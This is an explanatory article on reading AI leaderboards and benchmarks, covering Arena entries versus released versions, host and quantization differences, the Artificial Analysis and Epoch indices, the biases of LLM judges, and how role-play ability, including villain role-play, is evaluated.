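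The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken Arena's rules. Those rules are now stricter for companies that launch a model on Arena before releasing it elsewhere. They must confirm in writing that the Arena and released versions are identical, and make the model public within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it.

### Prompts, settings and compressed copies

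Two people who download the same weights can get different answers, for example because they use different system prompts. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, such as "be brief and admit when you are unsure". Arena lets a model's maker choose the system prompt for its entry, so a buyer who runs the model with a different prompt, or none, may get different answers from those Arena's voters saw.

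The reasoning setting determines how much reasoning a model does before it answers. In early 2025 Arena listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, once with extended reasoning and once without, so each setting had its own score. A buyer who turns reasoning down to save time should look for an entry with the same setting.

A chat template is the format that marks which words come from the user, which from the model and which from other software. A model learns one template in training and may misread the conversation if the program running it uses another. Errors are especially likely when the model calls a tool, which means writing a request for another program, such as a search engine, to carry out. The tool may reject the whole request because of one misplaced bracket.

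Compression changes a model's weights. The most common method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits. On Arena, the name of the largest Llama 3.1 model ended in "bf16", a 16-bit format. A four-bit copy would need about 203 gigabytes instead of 810, but the rounding changes the model's calculations, and Arena's voters didn't test that copy.

Short benchmarks can miss compression damage that long answers expose. This is partly why Moonshot's published tests for checking copies of its Kimi models, described in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, include a mathematics test that requires long answers. A small error early in a long calculation can spoil everything after it, while errors have little room to build up in a one-line answer.

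### The same model on different hosts

Many buyers rent an open model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, so the host chooses the software and many of the settings. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a comparison of hosts by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The firm ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on each host with problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and asked for high reasoning effort every time. The table gives the median scores.

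| Host | First results | Results on 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together.ai and three others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |

The test has 30 problems, so Parasail's median was only one problem below the best, and Azure's was four below. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's old version of vLLM, a free program for running open models, had ignored the request for high effort and used medium instead. After Microsoft updated it, Azure matched the best hosts. Anyone who had tried the model on Azure a few weeks earlier would have underestimated its ability at mathematics.

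CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models and advertised that they "retain original accuracy". Its copy solved 11 of the 30 problems in a typical run, compared with 28 on the best hosts. Willison thought the compression helped explain the low score. One company's result on one difficult test doesn't show that all compression does this much harm, but a buyer should test the copy they intend to use.

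Amazon also scored lower outside mathematics. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, cites results in which the model on Amazon's Bedrock service scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 4.9% lower on IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. Durner adds that higher scores have been reported since, so old figures for a host may no longer apply.

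Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot, had similar problems with tool calls. On Moonshot's own service, 1,286 of 4,000 test requests ended in a tool call, and every call had the correct format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to match that result by running the published weights in vLLM. The first attempt was "broken", although the weights came from Moonshot's download page. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* also reports that hosts differ significantly in how well the model calls tools, and warns that customers who choose a host by speed and price may overlook these differences.

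Hosts also differ in how much text they let a model take in at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared hosted open models and found that this limit varied. It also found that prices for popular models were fairly close, while speed varied much more. A contract that exceeds the text limit won't fit at all, whereas a slow host only delays the answer. Arena's votes offer little guidance on long documents, because in 2025 the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words.

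### A checklist for the entry and the version

1. Copy the full name of the leaderboard entry and compare it with the name on the download page. Look for a date, a reasoning setting, a number format or a word such as "experimental". If the names don't match, find the maker's explanation or ignore the score.
2. Check whether the score is preliminary. If it is, don't rely on a lead smaller than the margin printed beside it.
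3. Look for older candidates on Arena's list of retired models. If one is there, compare it with newer models on current prompts.
4. Find the system prompt and settings that the maker used for the entry. If the maker hasn't published them, judge the model by its answers with your own.
5. Ask the host which weights it runs, whether it has compressed them, how much text it accepts and whether it obeys the reasoning setting.
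6. Run the maker's verification tests if there are any. Otherwise, put at least 30 problems with known answers to both your copy and the maker's own service, several times each. Include some that need long answers, and tool calls if you plan to use them.
7. Record the exact revision of the weights, the software version, the number format, the system prompt, the settings, the host and the date. Repeat the tests whenever one of the first six changes, and every few months on a rented service, because the host may change something without telling its customers.

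## Using rankings to judge reasoning ability

Reasoning means working through several steps to reach an answer. A pharmacist, for example, works out a child's dose of medicine from the child's weight, the strength of the syrup and the number of doses a day. One wrong step makes the answer wrong, however well the explanation reads. Fixed benchmarks are the natural place to start when judging reasoning because they score the answer itself.

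### From a question to a score

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions from early 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question, without tools or worked examples, and the model answers in its own words. Another language model checks whether each answer matches the reference answer, and the score is the percentage that match. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026.

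With 1,000 questions, that score has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Small tests are much less precise. The same firm gives each model a set of 40 hard research problems five times. If a model always solved 20 of them and never solved the rest, its score of 50% would have a margin of about 15 points. The repeats show how consistent the model is, but they can't make up for having so few problems. Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise, because an unusually easy set helps both.

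### Merging many tests into one index

Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so some organisations combine many of them into an index. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. In version 5.0.1, knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for 25%. One test, HLE-Diamond, counts for 10% of the total, so a score of 68% on it adds 6.8 points.

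A model's total score can hide a weakness in reasoning. In figures that Raschka (2026) collected on 2 November, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work but only 13.0 for science. For someone who needs help with physics, the science score is more useful than the total. The total also depends partly on taste, because 15% of it comes from a test of long office projects in which LLM judges compare reports for analysis and presentation.

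Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a different method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates a capability, C, for each model, and a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the benchmark as the opponent, plus a slope that shows how sharply scores rise with capability. The table shows the expected scores on two imaginary benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

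| Model's capability | Hard benchmark (D = 150) | Easy benchmark (D = 130) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 98.2% |
| 155 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 160 | 88% | 99.8% |

The last two models' scores differ by 15 points on the hard benchmark and by less than half a point on the easy one. Hard tests therefore best distinguish the strongest models.

The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the method, links results from different tests through models that have taken several of them, much as chains of battles link models on an arena. Epoch requires at least four results per model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and leaves out arena scores because its formula only works with results between 0 and 1. It also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software, which are better guides for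 someone who needs a model for only one of these.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it later that month. Open-weight models have stayed some way behind. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by 8 points on average, or about four months of progress. In June, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, compared with 161.0 for Claude Fable 5.

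When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that relationship still held, a difference of 8 points would correspond to tasks about three times as long.

Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on version 4.3 of its index, which version 5 has since replaced. The best open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 44 each. Artificial Analysis labels Kimi K3 as open-weight, which settles the earlier doubt about whether its weights are public.

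### What can distort a benchmark score

A model can score well on a reasoning benchmark because its training data contained the problems, which is known as contamination. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. The model wrote out the rest word for word for more than half of the problems, and it also answered more than half correctly from the partial text. On a set of problems that appeared after the model's release, it completed none of the text word for word.

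Closed models may have memorised tests too, but Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them harder to benchmarks. If so, the ECI understates the real gap between open and closed models. Changes to the Artificial Analysis index in 2026 fit this idea. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, the firm replaced several tests, partly with ones whose questions are private. The older scores in this table come from Artificial Analysis (2026), its August update and Willison.

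| Model | Weights | July or August 2026 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 57 | 44 | −13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | open | 53 | 36 | −17 |

The two open models lost more than the two closed ones. But four models are a small sample, and the new tests are harder and include more work with business software, which open models may be worse at. The table does show that a buyer can't compare scores from different versions of the index.

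A benchmark is saturated when it becomes so easy that it no longer separates the best models. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. The exam can still separate leading models, but it won't for long if scores keep rising at this rate.

Some questions have the wrong official answer. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. A model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score only about 71% on them, and one that scored much higher would have to reproduce some of the errors. Marking can also go wrong. When Artificial Analysis changed its grader models and updated one test in August 2026, most totals moved by less than a point, but one moved by 2.7, so a two-point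 lead on the index is too small to justify choosing a model.

Scores also depend on settings. In the earlier comparison of hosts, gpt-oss-120b solved fewer maths problems when a host ran it at the wrong reasoning effort. The ECI can't show such differences. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning and at several reasoning levels, but gives every entry the same score, 155.55.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis began publishing an Endpoint Accuracy Index for open models rented from hosts. The company runs each model's official weights on its own machines and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of that result. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists limits on answer length as another cause of differences between hosts, besides those described earlier. A host well below 100% may not deliver the reasoning score that led the buyer to choose the model.

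### Arena's harder categories

Most prompts on an arena don't need much reasoning, so Arena also ranks models on selected groups of prompts. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes the first selection of difficult prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct labelled more than a million prompts on seven criteria, such as specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. "Hello" met none of them, while a request to solve an integral step by step met six. The Hard Prompts category then ranked models by people's votes on the roughly 20% of prompts that met at least six criteria.

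The smaller set of prompts changed some conclusions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was about level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall but fell well behind on the hard ones. Someone who looked only at the English ranking might have chosen the model for work it couldn't do.

Hard prompts later grew to about a third of the total. The stricter Expert category includes only 5.5% of prompts, which Arena picks for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they need. Arena also ranks models on coding and mathematics. In October 2025, it made the coding category smaller but more accurate by removing prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks.

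LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and Expert scores for 139 models in December 2025, with style control on. Two of these models show how much the general score can leave out.

| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |

On general prompts the two were practically tied. On Expert prompts Opus led by 105 points, which means about 65 wins in 100.

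The same comparison can help buyers choose between open models. Google's Gemma models scored 33 to 70 points lower on Expert prompts than on general ones, while the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 64 points higher. If a Gemma model and that Qwen3 model had tied on the general ranking, Qwen3 would have led by 97 to 134 points on the Expert one. Reasoning models had a median gain of 15 points on Expert prompts over general ones, while other models had a median loss of 9. But Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning than with it, so a buyer shouldn't choose a model only because it is labeled a reasoning model.

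The Expert ranking uses only 5.5% of the votes, so a 5-point margin of error on the general ranking grows to about 21 points there. A 105-point gap is well outside that margin, but a 15-point gap is within it.

### What voters can check

Even on a hard prompt, a vote is good evidence of reasoning only if the voter can tell which answer is right. Someone who asks for a working calculator can test it by using it, but someone who asks for a proof may be unable to find the one false step in two pages of algebra, and will probably vote for the clearer explanation.

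Arena's rankings for early September 2026, as reported by IT之家, fit this difference. The top ten models for general text were within 15 points of each other and the top ten for coding within 19, but the top ten for building web pages spanned 172. With that lead, the first-placed model would win about 73 votes in 100 against the tenth.

The web ranking separates strong models much more clearly than the text ranking does. Its voters may be better at checking the work because they see and use the finished page, whereas voters in the text ranking see code and have to run it themselves. Pages with errors also go to voters, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so a model can lose a vote because of a broken button. Building a whole page may also be harder than answering a typical coding question, which would widen the gaps between models even if voters were no better at checking.

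A working page can still have faults that visitors won't notice, such as insecure password storage. A buyer who needs secure or maintainable code should also use a benchmark that inspects the code itself. One example is FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 tasks graded on whether the person in charge of a project would accept the model's change.

### How well arena and benchmark ranks agree

The table compares five models on two of Arena's September rankings and on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index.

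| Model | Arena, text | Arena, web pages | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 | 1,629 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,504 | 1,762 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,493 | 1,688 | 51 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,489 | 1,674 | 44 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1,482 | 1,609 | 44 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. For these five models, the correlation with the index is 0.67 for the text ranking and 0.82 for the web ranking. Five models are too few for a precise figure, and Opus 5's text entry used a lower reasoning setting than its entries in the other two columns. But the text ranking and the index clearly disagree at the top, where Fable 5 comes first of the five on text and third on the index.

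The correlation would almost certainly be higher across all the models of the past three years, because each generation tends to improve on both measures. Such a correlation shows that an arena can distinguish a 2026 model from a 2023 one, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two current models.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June. In early September they had 1,505 and 1,507 points on Arena's text ranking, so voters would have split almost evenly between them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Fable 5 led by 5.4 points, 161.0 to 155.6. By Epoch's rough conversion, that lead would correspond to completing tasks about twice as long.

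The ECI gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 could be partly noise, since their intervals overlap (152.3 to 163.1 for Opus 4.6 and 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5). But Epoch sets GPT-5 at exactly 150 and still gives it an interval of 147.3 to 156.3, so the intervals seem to include uncertainty about the whole scale. That uncertainty would shift both Claude models' scores together, which would make the gap between them more certain than the overlap suggests.

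Settings explain some of the tie on Arena. The Opus entry with 1,505 points ran at high reasoning effort, while the Fable entry's name doesn't state a setting. The Opus entry without a stated setting scored 1,498, 9 points behind Fable 5, and their intervals don't overlap. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If this happened on Arena, voters sometimes judged the weaker model's answers.

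Even a 9-point lead means only about 51 wins in 100, so these differences can't be the whole explanation. The most likely remaining explanation is that both models answer most visitors' questions well enough that voters choose by taste. Hard prompts might reveal a difference, as they did between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, but coding prompts didn't. Opus 4.6 had 1,552 points on the coding ranking and Fable 5 had 1,551. Voters who read code without running it could also miss a difference.

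A buyer who needs a model for long, difficult problems should give more weight to the ECI gap. For letters and everyday questions, the Arena tie is more relevant, and Opus 4.6 cost half as much per word.

### How LLM judges compare answers

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few. MT-bench established the method of pairwise judging, in which GPT-4 reads a question and two models' answers, then picks a winner or declares a tie. ArenaHard uses the same method but compares every model with one fixed opponent.

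ArenaHard's makers reported a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own ranking. That sounds close to perfect, but a correlation can be very high while neighbouring models are in the wrong order. The usual formula for rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose an LLM judge ranks 20 models and swaps first with second place, third with fourth, and so on for nine of the ten pairs. Each swap adds 2 to the sum of d², which comes to 18. The correlation is then 0.986, although 18 of the 20 models are in the wrong place. A buyer could use such a ranking to rule out weak models, but not to choose between the top two.

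The correlation can also weaken once companies train their models for the test. The experiment with Cohere's model showed that training on Arena data can double a model's win rate on ArenaHard without improving its exam score.

Judging reasoning is especially difficult for a model that may get the problem wrong itself. In the MT-bench paper, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 comparisons of answers to maths questions, but only 3 when it was also given a reference solution. A wrong answer can mislead an LLM judge that has no reference solution, even on a problem the judge could solve when asked directly.

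When judging software, the judge can try the program. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,858 pairs of web pages from Arena, each with a person's vote. An LLM judge that read only the code agreed with 65.6% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. It agreed with 67.6% when given a screenshot, and with 69.1% after another model had clicked through the pages. Accuracy in judging whether particular features worked, which has a right answer, rose from 77.0% to 81.6%. The gain in predicting votes didn't appear with every judge; GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well from code alone.

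### Biases of LLM judges and their remedies

LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position. In the MT-bench study, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when the order of two similar answers was swapped. The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Chi and colleagues averaged the two results, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. This requires twice as many judgements but prevents either model from gaining an advantage from the order of the answers.

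Length can also mislead model judges. The MT-bench paper tested this by padding some answers with list items repeated in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model judged the padded version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Stronger judges resist such crude padding, but they may still favour a longer answer when the extra text looks useful. Style control can remove this effect from pairwise results, and Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it scores open-ended health answers.

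A judge may also favour models from its own family. In MT-bench's first tests, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, though the data were too limited to establish a bias. Artificial Analysis reduces the risk by drawing one of three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for each comparison. If the Claude judge favours Claude models, only about a third of the comparisons are affected.

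The remedy works less well for open models. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each get a judge from their own family about a third of the time, but Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 never do. If judges favour their own families, such a panel puts most open models at a small disadvantage. A buyer can reduce this disadvantage by adding an open model as a fourth judge, or by having people recheck a sample of the close results.

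### AutoEvals and reward models

On 30 July 2026, Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank a new model before enough people have voted on it. They use a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes to predict which answer people would prefer. Arena takes real prompts that other models have already answered, has the new model answer them too, and scores every answer with the reward model. If one answer scores 0.5 higher than another, it has a predicted 62% chance of winning, which counts as 0.62 of a vote. Arena then combines these predicted votes with people's votes on the other models to calculate its usual model scores. The whole process takes less than an hour.

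Arena tested AutoEvals on models released after the reward model's training data ended in April 2026. The rank correlation with people's votes was above 0.98. With 40 models, the correlation would still be 0.985 if every model were two places out, so Arena's results for pairs are more informative. AutoEvals identified the better model over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap exceeded 15 points. Within 5 points, people's votes couldn't separate the models either. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

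The reward model also predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges did. AutoEvals is therefore a good substitute for an arena, but it reproduces the arena's faults. If voters tend to prefer a confident wrong proof to a hesitant right one, a model trained on their votes will learn to prefer it too. For this reason, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) tests separately whether a judge agrees with human preference, using 16,038 pairs of answers, and whether it recognises correct answers, using 81,760 answers with known marks. Anyone using a judge to compare reasoning needs the second kind of result.

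### Which ranking to use for which task

| Task | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Maths or science questions with one right answer | New or private benchmarks, or the science or maths part of an index | Old public questions in the training data |
| Code that must pass tests | Private coding benchmarks | Different tools or reasoning settings |
| Web pages and small apps | Arena's web ranking | Faults that visitors can't see |
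| Professional questions with no agreed answer | Arena's Expert or field rankings, with style control | Wide margins and errors that voters miss |
| A model too new to have many votes | AutoEvals, for a shortlist only | Gaps of less than 15 points |
| Long proofs and calculations | Benchmarks that check every step | High scores from tests that mark only the final answer |

Models that tie on one ranking can be separated by another. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 both had 44 points on the Artificial Analysis index and were only 7 points apart on Arena's text ranking in early September. On the web ranking, Kimi K3 led by 65 points, enough to win about 59 of every 100 votes between the two. Someone building websites therefore has a reason to prefer Kimi K3, but someone solving physics problems still has to decide by licence, memory requirements and a trial.

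A good index score can also make a small model look nearly as capable as a much larger one. In August 2026, Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model needs about 54 gigabytes of memory and the larger about 1,500. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also had 53 points that month, and its score fell to 36 when the tests changed. Before relying on the smaller model for difficult reasoning, a buyer should check its score on the current version of the index and test it on problems that have never been online.

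## Using rankings to choose a model for role-play

Suppose a medical school wants a model to role-play a patient who drinks heavily and lies about it, so that students can practise drawing out the truth. Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong are little help in choosing the model, and Arena votes can measure only some of the qualities the school needs.

### What role-play requires

| What the model must do | Example | Could a general arena vote detect it? |
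|---|---|---|
| Know the character | The patient's job, family and symptoms match the case notes | Only if the voter knows the character |
| Stay consistent over many turns | He remembers in his tenth answer what he denied in his first | Rarely, because most votes follow a single exchange |
| Act against an assistant's usual manner | He lies, sulks and answers unhelpfully | Only if the visitor asked for such a character |
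| Move the story on | He mentions a recent fall, which a student can ask about | Partly |
| Keep the user interested | Students want to continue the interview | Yes |

Even when votes reflect good role-play, they have little effect on the overall score. Suppose 5% of an arena's battles involve role-play, and one model beats a rival in 60% of those and 50% of the rest. A ranking based only on role-play would put it 70 points ahead. In the general ranking, it would lead by about 3 points, which is effectively a tie.

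Researchers divide role-play in different ways. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) tests emotional understanding, decision-making, moral alignment and consistency. Role-play abilities don't necessarily improve together. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) found that picking out the relevant facts about a character and keeping within what that character would know were only weakly linked to the other abilities it tested. A model could therefore write a very natural patient who sometimes talks like a doctor.

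According to *RoleCDE* (2026), standard role-play benchmarks check whether a reply fits the character's background and style, but don't make the character choose between conflicting values. The patient faces this kind of conflict when he chooses between hiding his drinking and getting help.

### Villains and Arena rank

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, compared models' skill at playing villains with their Arena scores. They took 800 characters from scenes in novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with instructions to perform as an expert actor. An LLM judge then listed every lapse from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

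S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of the lapses, D_m is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times, with one lapse of severity 4 and one of severity 2, scores 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.5.

The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed and the selfish characters. A model could therefore also score lower when playing a patient who lies to protect himself, even though he isn't a villain.

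The table shows 8 of the 18 models that Yi and colleagues ranked on villains.

| Model | Villain rank | Villain score | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1 | 2.96 | 1,422 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning | 2 | 2.82 | 1,415 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 2.79 | 1,415 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2.75 | 1,451 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 2.62 | 1,417 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 14 | 2.53 | 1,447 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17 | 2.41 | 1,391 |
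| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 2.33 | 1,423 |

Across all 18 models, the correlation between the villain and Arena scores is only 0.04. Yi and colleagues conclude that general chat ability poorly predicts villain role-play. But their models were all fairly strong. The highest Arena score was 71 points above the lowest, which means the top model would win about 60 of 100 comparisons with the bottom one, so the result doesn't show that a much weaker model would play villains just as well. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

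The correlation is higher among open-weight models. Seven of the 18 entries had open weights, including the top three, and among those seven the correlation is 0.87. GLM-4.6 came first on both measures and DeepSeek V3 came last on both. The overall correlation is lower partly because four Claude entries did well on Arena but poorly as villains. Seven entries from three companies are a small sample, but they give no reason to ignore Arena scores altogether when choosing an open model. Arena scores still can't separate models that score about the same. Four of the seven were within two points of each other on Arena, while their villain scores ranged from 2.62 to 2.82.

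Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. In a scene where two scheming rulers try to outwit each other, GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the rulers insult and threaten each other. The judge also took off more points for negative traits (3.41 on average) than for positive ones (3.16), and deceit was among the most heavily penalized at 3.54.

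Other figures fit the safety-training explanation less well. Villains described as loyal lost 3.74 points on average, compared with 3.33 for those described as cruel, yet safety training hardly discourages loyalty. Yi and colleagues also didn't compare versions of the same model with and without safety training. Such training may well be part of the reason, but villains may also be harder to write, or harder for an LLM to judge.

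### The effect of language and reasoning

A model that plays characters well in one language may do much worse in another. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on group conversations in English and Chinese. GPT-4.1 compared each model's reply with one from a baseline model. A much better reply earned full marks, a slightly better one earned a third of the marks, a tie earned a sixth, and a worse reply earned nothing. A model that always tied with the baseline would therefore score about 17 out of 100.

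The baseline was stronger in English, so only the order of the models can be compared across languages.

| Model | English score | English rank | Chinese score | Chinese rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44.0 | 1 | 50.2 | 7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 36.5 | 2 | 46.3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.5 | 3 | 73.4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 31.7 | 5 | 69.3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 7 | 24.5 | 12 |
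| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 14.8 | 10 | 63.1 | 4 |

The ranks are among the 12 entries that Wu and colleagues tested in both languages. The rank correlation between the English and Chinese lists is only 0.17. A Chinese game studio that chose by the English results would have picked o3 and missed six entries that ranked above it in Chinese, all open-weight.

Reasoning raised most scores. For Qwen3 32B, it raised the English score from 14.8 to 27.3 and the Chinese score from 63.1 to 69.1. But on the Chinese test, all three sizes of Qwen3 also made up more facts about their characters when they reasoned. The patient might mention an operation that isn't in his case notes, and a student couldn't know it was a mistake. Wu and colleagues measured this by having another model search the judge's comments for signs of invented facts, so their count includes only errors the judge noticed.

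In the villain study, the seven models that could run with or without reasoning scored almost the same either way, averaging 2.57 with it and 2.59 without. Anyone choosing a model should therefore try both settings, and check the character's facts as well as the quality of the acting.

### Famous characters and invented ones

A model may play Harry Potter well because it has read a great deal about him, but it can't have read about the medical school's patient. In FURINA, every model did better with established characters than with invented ones, but the gap varied widely between models. In English, DeepSeek R1 led GPT-4o by 20 points on established characters (45.5 to 25.3) and by only 2 on invented ones (26.4 to 24.1). Someone who looked only at the scores for established characters would greatly overestimate R1's advantage in playing the patient.

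Established and invented characters may differ in more than fame, so Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested each character with its name and with a neutral label instead, leaving the profile unchanged. The table shows the character-consistency scores on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | With name | Without name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.25 | 3.23 |
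| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.79 |

Only GPT-4o's fall was large enough to rule out chance. On a second benchmark, an LLM judge preferred the named versions more often for all three models. Names therefore seem to help, but less than the FURINA results might suggest.

This test probably understates how much models rely on memory. Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character the model was playing, so a profile of Harry Potter still mentioned Ron and Hermione. A model could easily guess the character from those names. Using an invented character avoids this problem.

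Peng and Chen also tried adding a personality type to each profile. On a subset of the characters, this raised GPT-4o's consistency score from 2.80 to as much as 2.98, but did not improve Llama's. A better description can therefore change which of two models ranks higher, so anyone choosing between models should compare them with the description they plan to use.

### The right behaviour at the right point in the story

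Characters also change. The patient may deny everything at first and admit the truth once a student has earned his trust. In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could follow such changes, using 25 characters from five novels. They asked each model the same question at different points in a story. In one case, a former bully returns after ten years to ask Harry Potter for help. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate later, and agree by the end.

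The researchers tested each model with several kinds of background material. The table shows each model's scores, out of 100, with only the character's name and the chapter, and then with added notes on how the character had changed so far.

| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 37.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained for this task | 43.0 | 56.9 |
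| Qwen3 32B, trained for this task | 49.9 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.4 | 62.4 |

With the notes, Qwen3 8B almost matched Qwen3 32B without them. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one 64, so writing better notes could let a buyer use much less hardware. Notes about 40 times shorter, which gave little more than what was changing and the current stage, worked nearly as well for Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

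Special training helped even more. With notes, the trained 8B model beat the ordinary 32B one by almost 7 points. It was trained on other novels, so it couldn't repeat answers it had seen, but the training used the same kind of question. Song and colleagues acknowledge that one automated process produced both the notes and the reference answers. Some of the gain from the notes may therefore come from matching that process's interpretation of the character, which a human reader might dispute.

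### Where general strength helps

The strongest case for using general rankings comes from comparing models of very different ability. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had models play ordinary people, whose profiles were based on blog posts, in conversations with other characters. It used LLM judges instead of public votes to score eight qualities, including knowledge, emotion and adaptability, from 1 to 5.

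| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.09 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.96 |

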